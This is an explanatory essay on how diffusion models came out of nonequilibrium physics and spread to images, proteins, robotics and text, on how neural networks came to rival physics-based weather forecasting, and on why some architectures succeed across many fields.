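Writing code is also only part of developing software. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026. "Led" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, which included doing large pieces under close human direction.

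## How did an idea from nonequilibrium physics become an image generator?

A diffusion model is a procedure for training a network and then generating samples with it, unlike the transformer, which moved into vision, biology and programming as an architecture. Part of the procedure came from physics in 2015. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes diffusion models as the backbone of image generators such as DALL·E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, but for the first five years nobody had shown that the 2015 method could produce high-quality pictures.

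### What the 2015 method took from physics

To generate pictures, a model has to capture which pictures are likely. One approach is to train a network that gives every possible picture a positive number, higher for more realistic pictures. Dividing each number by the total for all possible pictures turns it into a probability. But a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits, and no computer can add up the total. Simple formulas with a known total, such as the bell curve, avoid this problem but can't describe photographs.

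Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, found a way around Z. They repeatedly added a little random noise to the data until only noise remained, then trained a model to undo the steps one at a time. Undoing the whole process at once would be hopeless, just as nobody can tell from evenly tinted water where the drop of ink fell. A small step is much easier to undo. The mathematician William Feller had shown in 1949 that if a small step adds noise in the shape of a bell curve, the reverse step has the same shape, so the model only has to estimate the curve's centre and width at each step.

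Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also needed to calculate the probability that the finished model assigns to a given picture, and they used an idea from the physicist Christopher Jarzynski. In 1997 he showed how to calculate a property of a system at equilibrium by averaging over many runs of a process that pushes it out of equilibrium. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took a similar average over many noising paths, comparing each path's probability in the forward process with its probability in the learned reverse. If the steps are infinitely small and the reversal is perfect, the two probabilities match and a single path is enough. Physicists call such an infinitely slow process quasi-static.

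The 2015 paper points out that machine-learning researchers already knew Jarzynski's result as annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that Radford Neal published in 2001.

### One pixel, step by step

The version that most later work uses comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. A single formula gives the noisy picture at any step t, without running through the steps before it:

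x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original picture, with pixel values between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number ᾱ_t sets the mixture of picture and noise. It falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the thousandth and last step, when less than 1% of each pixel's original value is left.

Take one bright pixel with x_0 = 0.8, at a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, and suppose the noise happens to be ε = −0.5. Then

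x_t = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.4 − 0.433 = −0.033

The pixel is now a middling grey. Anyone who knew the noise exactly could recover the original by solving the formula for x_0:

x_0 = (−0.033 + 0.433) / 0.5 = 0.8

The network has to estimate the noise from the noisy picture. Its training loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. If it predicts −0.4 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.01 and the implied original value is about 0.63 instead of 0.8. One pixel alone would give the network almost nothing to go on, but it receives the whole picture. A dark speck in an otherwise bright sky, for example, is probably noise.

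Training repeats this with random pictures, random steps and fresh noise. To generate a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise and applies the trained network at every step from the last to the first:

x_(t−1) = (x_t − (1 − α_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t z

Here α_t is the share of the signal's variance that step t preserves, ᾱ_t is the product of these shares up to step t, z is fresh noise, and σ_t sets the size of that noise. The formula removes a small part of the predicted noise and adds a little new noise. Large shapes appear first and details last. Because the starting noise is random, each run produces a different picture.

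### Modest pictures in 2015

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested their method mostly on small or artificial datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they estimated how well each model's samples matched real digits, where a higher score is better. Diffusion scored 317 bits, a generative adversarial network scored 325, and real digits from the training set scored 349.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network learns to produce pictures that a second network misclassifies as real, while the second learns to tell them from real ones. GANs were a year old at the time, and diffusion came close to them on digits. It also set a record on "dead leaves", artificial pictures of overlapping circles, with 1.489 bits per pixel against 1.244 for the previous best model. On bark textures, it filled in a missing square of 100 by 100 pixels and continued a crack from the surrounding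 picture.

These were respectable results for a new method, but GANs improved much faster over the next few years. A few groups still built on the idea of learning to reverse a noising process. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) wrote that such methods tended to produce blurry pictures, and called the 2015 version "not very scalable" because training it required simulating thousands of steps.

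### A second route, through statistics

Song and Ermon started from a different quantity, the score, written ∇ log p(x). At any point in the space of possible pictures, the score is the direction in which probability rises fastest. It doesn't depend on Z, because dividing every probability by the same number doesn't change that direction. A computer can generate a picture by starting anywhere and repeatedly taking a small step along the score and adding a little random noise. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics, after the physicist who described the random motion of particles in 1908.

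Langevin dynamics fails if the network learns scores only from clean photographs. Almost every random starting point looks nothing like a photograph, so the network has no examples there from which to learn the right direction. The method also has trouble when the data form separate clusters. Song and Ermon tested it on a toy dataset with a fifth of the points in one cluster and the rest in another, and it got the proportions wrong even with the exact scores.

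They solved both problems by adding noise at ten strengths and training one network on all of them. Heavy noise spreads the examples into the empty regions. The sampler takes 100 steps at each strength, from the heaviest noise down to noise too faint to see. With only the faintest noise, the method produced no reasonable pictures.

### Scoring generated pictures

Comparing generators requires a score for pictures that have no correct answer. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the one that became standard, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. It passes real and generated pictures through Inception, a network trained to label photographs, and records the values of one of its last layers. It then compares the averages m and the covariances C (how much the values vary, and vary together) of the two sets:

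FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2))

The subscript w marks real-world pictures, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. A lower FID is better. If only one value is recorded for each picture, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real pictures have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated ones have 2.5 and 0.4, the FID is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. A generator that kept producing the same flawless picture, with a value of 2, would score 0 + 1 = 1, so the measure penalises a lack of variety.

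Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they blurred photographs, covered parts of them with black rectangles or twisted them into swirls. But the score also depends on what Inception detects and which real pictures are used for comparison. Ho and colleagues reported a best FID of 3.17 against the training pictures, which is the usual comparison, and 5.24 against pictures the model had not been trained on.

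### From 25 to 3 in a year

On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs used to test the Image Transformer, Song and Ermon's model had an FID of 25.32. The best GAN in their table that also worked without labels had 21.7. A year later, Ho and colleagues reached 3.17.

Changing the loss had the biggest measured effect. The 2015 theory leads to a loss that weights the steps unequally. With that loss, fixed step widths and the new noise-predicting network, the FID was 13.51. When the team dropped the weights and used the plain squared error shown above, the FID fell to 3.17. The plain version puts less emphasis on removing the last faint traces of noise, so training focuses on the harder steps. Ho and colleagues found the simplification by connecting diffusion with Song and Ermon's method, and they considered the connection one of their main contributions.

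The new model did not do better on every measure. By the Image Transformer's measure, it needed up to 3.75 bits per colour value, while a transformer that predicts pixels in order needed 2.80. More than half of the new model's bits described details too fine to see. Apparently a model can produce convincing pictures while predicting exact pixel values rather badly. The 2015 paper had emphasised the probabilities a model assigns to such values.

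In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) moved on to larger and more varied photographs, where GANs were still ahead. They suspected that this was partly because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures. They added more attention heads, attention at more scales and a building block from BigGAN, a leading GAN, which together lowered the FID on 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet pictures from 13.2 to 10.2. For pictures of bedrooms and cats, which required no labels, the architecture changes were enough to beat the best GANs.

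On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels they were not enough. The improved model scored 10.94 and BigGAN-deep 6.95. Dhariwal and Nichol then added guidance. A second network, trained to label noisy pictures, works out at each step how small changes to the pixels would raise the probability of the desired label, say "corgi". The sampler moves the picture slightly in that direction:

new centre = μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y | x_t)

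Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the ordinary reverse step, y is the label and s is the strength of the guidance. The FID fell to 4.59 with s = 1. It rose again to 9.11 with s = 10 because the pictures, though they matched their labels better, varied less. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already described part of this method in their 2015 paper, which showed how to combine a diffusion model with a second probability at every step.

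| Work | Pictures | FID of its model | FID of the best comparable GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ermon, 2019 | CIFAR-10, no labels | 25.32 | 21.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10, no labels | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4.59 | 6.95 |

GANs improved almost as much as diffusion models between 2019 and 2020, so the 2020 diffusion model only narrowly overtook them. One GAN, which used labels, was still ahead on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 2.67.

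The diffusion model beat BigGAN-deep on ImageNet mainly because its images were more varied. Dhariwal and Nichol judged single pictures from the two systems to be of similar quality, but their model also produced things that BigGAN-deep left out, such as close-ups of ostrich heads and a tench without an angler holding it. On a measure of how much of the real variety a model covers, it scored 0.52 and BigGAN-deep scored 0.28. FID may also overstate the benefit of guidance somewhat, since both use networks trained to label photographs. Diffusion was also slower, with the best results taking 250 passes through the network, while a GAN needs one. With 25 passes, the diffusion model's FID was 5.44, which was still better than the GAN's.

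### How much of it was physics?

Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) presents the history as a discovery from physics. In The Broodle's reprint, the model "lay dormant" until two graduate students made technical breakthroughs. The order of events is broadly right, but the account leaves out how much came from outside physics.

The loss has a separate origin in statistics. In 2011 Pascal Vincent was studying denoising autoencoders, networks that learn by cleaning up corrupted inputs, and showed that such training amounts to estimating the score. His argument takes only a few lines to connect with diffusion. Add noise of strength σ to a picture x, so that x̃ = x + σε. Vincent's loss trains a network s(x̃) to match the direction back to the clean picture:

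−(x̃ − x) / σ² = −ε / σ

Writing the network's output as s = −ε_θ / σ and multiplying the squared error by σ² gives ‖ε − ε_θ‖², which is the 2020 loss apart from a rescaling of the picture. For the pixel in the example, the target is 0.5 / 0.866, or about 0.58. The positive sign means that making the pixel brighter brings it closer to the original.

Song and Ermon built on this result. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had only listed score matching among existing techniques. So a researcher could have reached the modern loss without Jarzynski's equality, although Song and Ermon's sampling procedure also came from a physicist. Wojtowytsch's mathematical overview, *Diffusion models* (2026), dates the theoretical foundations to the 1980s.

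Physicists are still working out the connection between diffusion models and thermodynamics. Ding, Quan and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, defined a new form of entropy production that measures how far the learned reverse process departs from a true reversal of the noising. They proved that its average is exactly proportional to the score-matching loss, and wrote that no earlier work had linked that loss directly to thermodynamic principles. The proof supports the analogy with physics, but it came six years after the loss had been shown to work in practice.

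Generative models have also succeeded without originating in physics. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Equilibrium* that nonequilibrium physics should guide future generative models, but they list GANs and next-element predictors, the two strongest rivals of diffusion, among the methods that physics did not inspire.

### The network inside

The procedure borrowed from physics needed a neural network, and most of that network's design came from biomedical imaging. In 2015 Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox designed the U-Net to divide biomedical images into regions, for example by marking which pixels of a microscope image belong to a cell. The first half of this convolutional network shrinks the image in stages, so that its filters cover increasingly large areas, and the second half enlarges it again. Direct connections carry fine detail from each stage of the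 first half to the matching stage of the second.

Song and Ermon explained that the U-Net's design suited them because their network had to produce an output of the same shape as its input, as networks that label every pixel already do. Predicting the noise in every pixel is a similar task. Dhariwal and Nichol credit Ho and colleagues with introducing the U-Net to diffusion models, but a year earlier Song and Ermon had combined its design with filters that have gaps, which also came from image segmentation.

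This is architecture transfer in the strict sense. Ho and colleagues also took two parts from the transformer. They added self-attention at one scale of the image, and they used the sine and cosine waves that had marked word positions in translation to give the network the current noise step. The reversal of a gradual noising process is a borrowed idea rather than a borrowed architecture.

No experiment shows exactly how much of the improvement came from the U-Net and how much from the change in loss. According to Dhariwal and Nichol, other researchers found that the U-Net substantially improved picture quality over the earlier networks used for score matching. Ho and colleagues compared losses on the same network and found a fourfold difference in FID, so both changes evidently mattered. The U-Net had been available since 2015, and its design required nothing that was new in 2020.

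### What the researchers expected

In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues made the mathematical claim that their algorithm "can learn a fit to any data distribution", which would cover photographs, proteins and speech. They did not predict that it would overtake GANs or become a tool for making art. The applications they demonstrated were removing noise and filling in gaps.

Song and Ermon concentrated on images and left networks for other kinds of data to future work. In 2020, Ho and colleagues looked forward to trying diffusion on other kinds of data and wrote that the models "might also become viable for creative uses in art, photography, and music". They also warned of fake pictures of politicians. The forecast was correct, though hedged and undated, and it appeared in a section on wider effects that also mentioned data compression. By May 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol could cite two groups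 that had made diffusion work well for audio.

Dhariwal and Nichol made the most specific suggestion, which was to steer a diffusion model with a written caption by replacing their label classifier with a version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. OpenAI, where both worked, announced DALL·E 2 less than a year later. They were close to the work, so their suggestion was more a research plan than a forecast, but they published it before the result.

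Later remarks are weaker evidence of foresight. Yang Song told Quanta that many techniques "initially invented by physicists" are now very important in machine learning. He was explaining a success that was already obvious and did not say what he had expected in 2019.

### Proteins, drugs and robots

By 2024 diffusion had spread to video, protein and materials design, and weather forecasting (as in Google DeepMind's GenCast), according to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024). Each field used recognisably the same procedure with different data and usually a different network.

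RFdiffusion, which David Baker's group at the University of Washington published in 2023, designs new proteins. It starts with amino acids at random positions and orientations and moves them step by step into a plausible shape. A separate network then chooses a sequence that should fold into it. In the laboratory, the group tested designs each meant to attach to one of five target proteins, and 19% succeeded, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's earlier method.

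RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, also depended on weights trained to predict how existing proteins fold. Its developers began with the weights of RoseTTAFold, their group's structure predictor, and found that starting from untrained weights worked much less well.

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, uses diffusion to predict structures. AlphaFold 2 placed rigid groups of atoms, but AlphaFold 3 generates the positions of individual atoms directly, which makes it easier to include DNA, drug molecules and metal ions. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Lee, 2026) reports that the model was 50% more accurate than the best traditional methods on PoseBusters, a test of how small molecules attach to proteins. It did this without being given the protein's measured structure. The comparison doesn't show how much diffusion contributed, because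 the rest of the network changed too.

Generating shapes also brought a new kind of error. AlphaFold 3's developers found that the model could give an orderly structure to parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, so they added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data to reduce this. Chakraborty and colleagues list proteins that move or take several shapes among the remaining problems.

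In robotics, diffusion models generate a short sequence of movements instead of an image. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) uses the same noising formula as Ho and colleagues and the same task of predicting the noise, ε. Diffusion suits robotics because a task often has several good solutions. A gripper can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a network trained to predict the average movement would steer straight into it. A diffusion model settles on one side as it removes the noise.

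The best-known system, Diffusion Policy, came from Columbia University, the Toyota Research Institute and MIT in 2023. Its developers reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier learning methods on 12 manipulation tasks. As Dhariwal and Nichol had noted for images, repeated passes through the network take time, which is a weakness when a robot has to react quickly.

### Text

Text is a harder case because words, unlike pixel brightness, have no intermediate values. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had tried a version for discrete data in 2015. They trained a model on strings of 20 zeros and ones with a 1 in every fifth place, using random flips as the noise, and the model learned the pattern almost perfectly.

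Current text diffusion models mostly use masking, which replaces tokens with a blank. Ho and colleagues observed in 2020 that ordinary next-element prediction is a special case of this. If the noising process blanks out one element at a time in a fixed order, reversing it means predicting the elements one by one. They speculated that bell-curve noise suited images better than masking. Masking text in random order lets a model fill in several words at once and use the words on both sides of each blank.

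Researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group tested this at scale with LLaDA, a transformer with 8 billion weights that they released in February 2025. They trained it to restore a random share of the tokens in each text, which they had masked. To write an answer, it starts with only blanks and fills them in over several rounds. LLaDA showed that a capable language model doesn't have to work from left to right. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, compared with 65.4% for Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, which writes one token after another.

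Companies have mainly pursued speed. In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, and reported that it generated 1,479 tokens per second. It scored 89.6% on HumanEval, the programming test from the Codex paper, close to the 90.2% scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model from the same company. It did much worse than Flash-Lite on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scoring 40.4% to Flash-Lite's 56.5%.

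## Did meteorologists expect image and language networks to rival weather simulation?

Weather forecasting is one of the better-documented cases, because specialists wrote down what they expected of neural networks shortly before the networks succeeded. In 2018 and 2021, researchers who knew both fields thought networks would struggle to compete with simulations of the atmosphere. In November 2022, a transformer adapted from image recognition beat Europe's leading simulation on most measures.

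### Simulation and the ERA5 archive

Conventional forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, starts from millions of measurements a day by satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. These leave large gaps, so data assimilation combines them with an earlier forecast to estimate temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. A supercomputer then solves the equations of motion, mass and energy for each point, a few minutes of weather at a time. Approximate formulas represent anything smaller than a grid cell, such as individual clouds. In the 1950s, a one-day forecast of a single variable on a 700-kilometre grid took 24 hours to compute, according to *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*.

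The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a simulation called the IFS, which divides the atmosphere into 137 layers and advances in 9-minute steps. ECMWF's 2025 retrospective, *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, reports that a ten-day forecast takes about half an hour on some 50 linked computers.

ECMWF also produced ERA5, the archive that made training possible. To build it, ECMWF ran a weather model over past decades and continually corrected it with the observations of the time. The archive contains hourly estimates of the global weather with no gaps, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. Any moment in the archive can serve as a training example, with the weather a few hours later as the right answer.

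### A toy model in 2018

In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) of ECMWF made the first attempt to replace a global forecast model with a network trained on such data. Their network predicted only one quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Forecasters call it Z500 and use it as a standard test because it shows the large-scale flow of air. The grid had only 1,860 points, and the training set had 67,200 hourly maps.

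One version of their network took in the whole map and did little better than assuming that nothing would change. The other predicted the change at each point from the surrounding 9 by 9 square, using the same weights nearly everywhere on the globe, much as a convolutional network does. It beat the no-change forecast for all five days of the test, and it also beat a very coarse version of the IFS for the first part of the forecast.

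Dueben and Bauer wrote that physics-based models "may become obsolete", but they concluded that it would be difficult for networks of this kind to compete at medium and long range. They argued that a competitive network would need at least as many variables as a conventional model. They also thought it would need short time steps, since their attempts at 6-hour and daily steps had mostly failed, and that the steps would probably have to shrink as the grid became finer.

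The networks that succeeded four years later contradicted both expectations. They typically advanced the forecast 6 hours at a time on a grid more than twenty times as fine, and described the atmosphere with about 13 levels and a few basic variables, without representing clouds.

### Expectations in 2020 and 2021

*Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a set of teaching slides from about 2020, explains that conventional forecasts were hard to beat because simulations tracked about a billion variables and drew on decades of research. In January 2021, ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning, with Dueben and Bauer among its authors. Under the plan, machine learning would be "fully integrated" into the existing forecasting system by 2031, for example to speed up parts of the simulation or correct its errors. Forecasting with a network alone was one row in a long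 table of projects. The roadmap set no scientific milestones because its authors thought it "would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs".

A month later, eight researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany addressed the question in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021). They thought it "not inconceivable" that simulations would one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. Existing attempts forecast no more than a day ahead or used only a small part of the available data. Extreme weather was another obstacle, because a network learning to predict very heavy rain in Germany would have fewer than ten examples per location in a decade.

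Schultz and colleagues asked whether networks could replace the whole process, from raw observations to finished forecasts, while the networks of 2022 replaced only the simulation in the middle. In 2025, ECMWF still considered machine learning behind physics-based methods at data assimilation, the step that uses observations to set the simulation's starting conditions, so the call for breakthroughs was partly right. Schultz and colleagues also expected success to "hinge on the consideration of physical constraints" in the network's design, such as a rule that air can't appear from nowhere, but the successful networks mostly had no such rules.

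They also did not anticipate which designs would work. Their table of modern architectures and early weather applications, current to July 2020, includes convolutional networks, LSTMs and generative adversarial networks, but no transformers, graph networks or diffusion models. They did quote a 2019 review by Markus Reichstein and colleagues, who called for new designs that could capture "long-range relationships" as well as local ones. Self-attention does this, though Reichstein and colleagues did not mention it in the quoted passage.

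A group at the University of Washington was more hopeful. In *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?*, Durran (2021) presented a convolutional network that forecast six variables in 12-hour steps. By April 2022, the group had changed its title from a question to an aim, *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction* (Durran, Weyn and colleagues, 2022). The titles show that some atmospheric scientists took replacement seriously, but they don't show when those scientists expected it to happen.

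ECMWF says that until 2022, it and other weather centres treated replacing the simulation with machine learning as "a testbed and scientific playground". These centres had built the simulations, so they may have been inclined to defend them. The 2021 roadmap says that specialists sometimes saw machine learning as a threat. But ECMWF staff had also written the first paper on replacing the simulation this way and helped create WeatherBench, a public dataset for testing such replacements.

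### The borrowed designs

In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, who was working without an affiliation, published a network that outperformed the main American global model, the GFS. He used a graph network, a design for data made up of objects and the connections between them. Here the objects are points on the globe. Each point i has a list of numbers hᵢ that describes its weather, and in every round it receives a message from each connected point j:

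mᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

new hᵢ = hᵢ + g(hᵢ, Σⱼ mᵢⱼ)

Here eᵢⱼ describes the connection, such as its length and direction, and f and g are small neural networks that use the same weights everywhere on the globe. Unlike a convolution, the method doesn't require a rectangular grid, which helps because lines of longitude converge at the poles. After several rounds, the network converts the result into a predicted change and adds it to the current weather to get the forecast for 6 hours later. It repeats the process to forecast further ahead.

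About a week later, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), from NVIDIA and several universities and laboratories, presented a network in *FourCastNet* that built on the Vision Transformer, which cuts images into patches. A weather map at ERA5's full resolution has about a million points, or 16,200 patches of 8 by 8 points, so full attention would compare some 262 million pairs. FourCastNet instead uses a Fourier transform to break the map into waves of different lengths, adjusts the waves with learned weights and converts them back, so every patch can influence every other without pairwise comparisons. In a follow-up, also titled *FourCastNet*, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) wrote that its accuracy was "approaching" the state of the art and that its forecasts were about 100,000 times faster than simulation.

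Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (2022) was the first network whose developers reported beating the IFS on most variables. It is a three-dimensional version of the Swin Transformer, the image network that applies attention within local windows. Huawei trained separate versions for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and combined them to keep the number of steps small, since errors build up with each step. A five-day forecast takes five steps, compared with 800 in the IFS. At five days, the typical error in Z500 was about 30 metres for Pangu-Weather and about 34 for the IFS.

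Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in December 2022. It extended Keisler's approach with a finer grid and connections of several lengths, which let information cross an ocean in a few rounds. A year later the company introduced GenCast, a diffusion model that generates a different plausible version of the weather 12 hours ahead each time it runs. Forecasters use sets of such runs, called ensembles, to estimate how likely a storm is. ECMWF produces its ensemble by running the IFS 50 times with slight variations.

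| System | First published | Design | Early result against ECMWF's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | Vision transformer with Fourier transforms | About equal on large-scale variables at short range |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | Three-dimensional Swin Transformer | 11% lower error in Z500 at five days |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | Graph network | Better on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time, up to ten days |
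| GenCast | December 2023 | Diffusion model | Better than the 50-run ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations, up to 15 days |

ECMWF gives GraphCast's share as over 99%, which matches the published result only if the stratosphere is left out.

So within a year, three different designs came close to the IFS or overtook it. ECMWF's Mat Chantry notes in a slide presentation published by GEWEX (2025), an international climate research project, that many architectures have worked and that all of them "share weights across space to some extent". Dueben and Bauer's better network also shared weights across space in 2018. This suggests that no single borrowed architecture was essential, and that much of the success came from ERA5 and the much larger networks that companies could train on it.

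### Were the scores misleading?

Meteorologists had good reasons to doubt the first results, which came mostly from technology companies and had not yet been peer reviewed. The developers had started their forecasts from ERA5, which uses more recent observations than a live forecast can, and had trained their models in a way that rewarded blurred maps.

Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. The town it hits will have winds of 120 km/h and the other 20 km/h. A forecaster who picks one town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 100 km/h in both towns, so the average squared error is 5,000. Predicting 70 km/h for both towns is always wrong by 50 km/h, so the squared error is only 2,500. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict 70 km/h for both, although neither town will have that wind.

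In early 2023, ECMWF began running the networks on live data and publishing their forecasts beside its own. Both effects had inflated the scores, but they did not account for all of the improvement. The networks remained weak on small-scale extremes, such as the strongest winds in a tropical cyclone.

Ensembles offer a way around blurring, because each run can commit to one town. GenCast does this with diffusion. ECMWF tried diffusion too, but got more accurate forecasts with less computation by training directly on a standard score for ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score:

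CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is the actual value, and x and x′ are forecasts from the ensemble. If the wind in one town turns out to be 120 km/h, an ensemble that predicts 120 and 20 scores 50 − 25 = 25, while one in which every member predicts 70 scores 50. Lower scores are better, so the ensemble with sharp forecasts now gets the better score.

ECMWF started using its own network, the AIFS, for official forecasts in February 2025, and added the ensemble version in July. The AIFS is a graph network that builds on Keisler's work and GraphCast. The single-forecast version beats the IFS on the great majority of scores. Such networks produce a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on one graphics chip, using roughly a thousandth of the energy the simulation needs, excluding training and data assimilation.

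### Unprecedented weather and dependence on physics

A network may also fail when the weather differs from anything in its training data. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning*, listed this among the main challenges, along with the lack of physical constraints.

The evidence so far is mixed. In April 2024, experimental versions of the AIFS predicted record rain in Dubai well in advance. They underestimated the amount, but so did the IFS ensemble. ECMWF attributes the early prediction to networks' ability to apply what they have learned about heavy rain elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Chicago tested a harder case by removing the strongest tropical cyclones worldwide from a network's training data, and the network could not produce storms of that strength.

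The networks still depend on the simulations they outperform. A physics-based model helped create ERA5, and data assimilation with such a model usually supplies the starting point for each forecast. *WeatherNext 3*, a paper on Google DeepMind's latest weather model, acknowledges that any bias in ERA5 or the starting point carries over to the network. That model also takes in recent satellite images and learns from weather-station measurements. The system in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* needs no physics-based starting point once trained, though it learned partly from ERA5. ECMWF has built a prototype called GraphDOP that uses only observations, but its forecasts are still less accurate than those of the IFS.

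ECMWF expects networks to become the default for most forecasting, but it also expects physical models to remain for the foreseeable future. It says a network might have no useful precedent for an event such as a large volcanic eruption.

### Hurricanes in 2026

Forecasts of where hurricanes will go have improved the most visibly. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported error figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Through September 6, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. It also beat the center's official track forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and an older method that combines several models did better.

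In August, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of a model whose forecasts could give an extra day of warning. A study in *Nature* the same month found the model's three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. The company uses the same model for hurricanes and everyday weather.

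When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October, conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

ECMWF's network also predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when applied to the 2025 storms, though it doesn't yet cover the ensemble.

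The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, but its specialists still decide how much weight to give each one. Part of their job is to keep forecasts steady, since a city can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much smaller track error than the official forecast, but its early predictions changed far more from one run to the next.

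## Why do some architectures work in many fields, and where do they fail?

Success in weather forecasting didn't depend on any single design, but the transformer has also done well with text, photographs, proteins and code. There are four main explanations for this range. Engineers can cut almost any data into tokens. Designs with few built-in assumptions overtake specialised ones once data and compute are plentiful. The transformer suits the chips that researchers happen to have. So many people work on it that it improves faster than its rivals. All four explanations fit the successes, so failures are more useful for deciding between them.

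### What each explanation predicts

An engineer moving a transformer into a new field mainly has to decide what one token will be, such as an image patch or an amino acid. This explains why people can try the transformer almost anywhere, but not why it does well, since a recurrent network can read the same tokens. If its success does come from the tokens, results should depend heavily on how engineers divide the data.

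In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known argument for designs with few assumptions. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress later levels off.

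This predicts that specialised designs will do better when data and compute are scarce, but that general ones will overtake them as both grow. Image transformers overtook ResNets as the number of training photographs grew. Nineteen months before that result, Sutton himself still listed convolution among the few assumptions that modern vision networks needed.

AlphaFold 2 is harder to reconcile with Sutton's advice to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", because DeepMind succeeded partly by building spatial geometry into the network. Five years later, a plain transformer trained on millions of predicted structures came close to matching it on some proteins. Sutton's claim is about an unspecified long run, so it isn't refuted by a specialised design that performs better for five years, but it is also little help in predicting which design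 will succeed next.

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks needed suitable chips to succeed. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but training requires huge numbers of matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handle slowly. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

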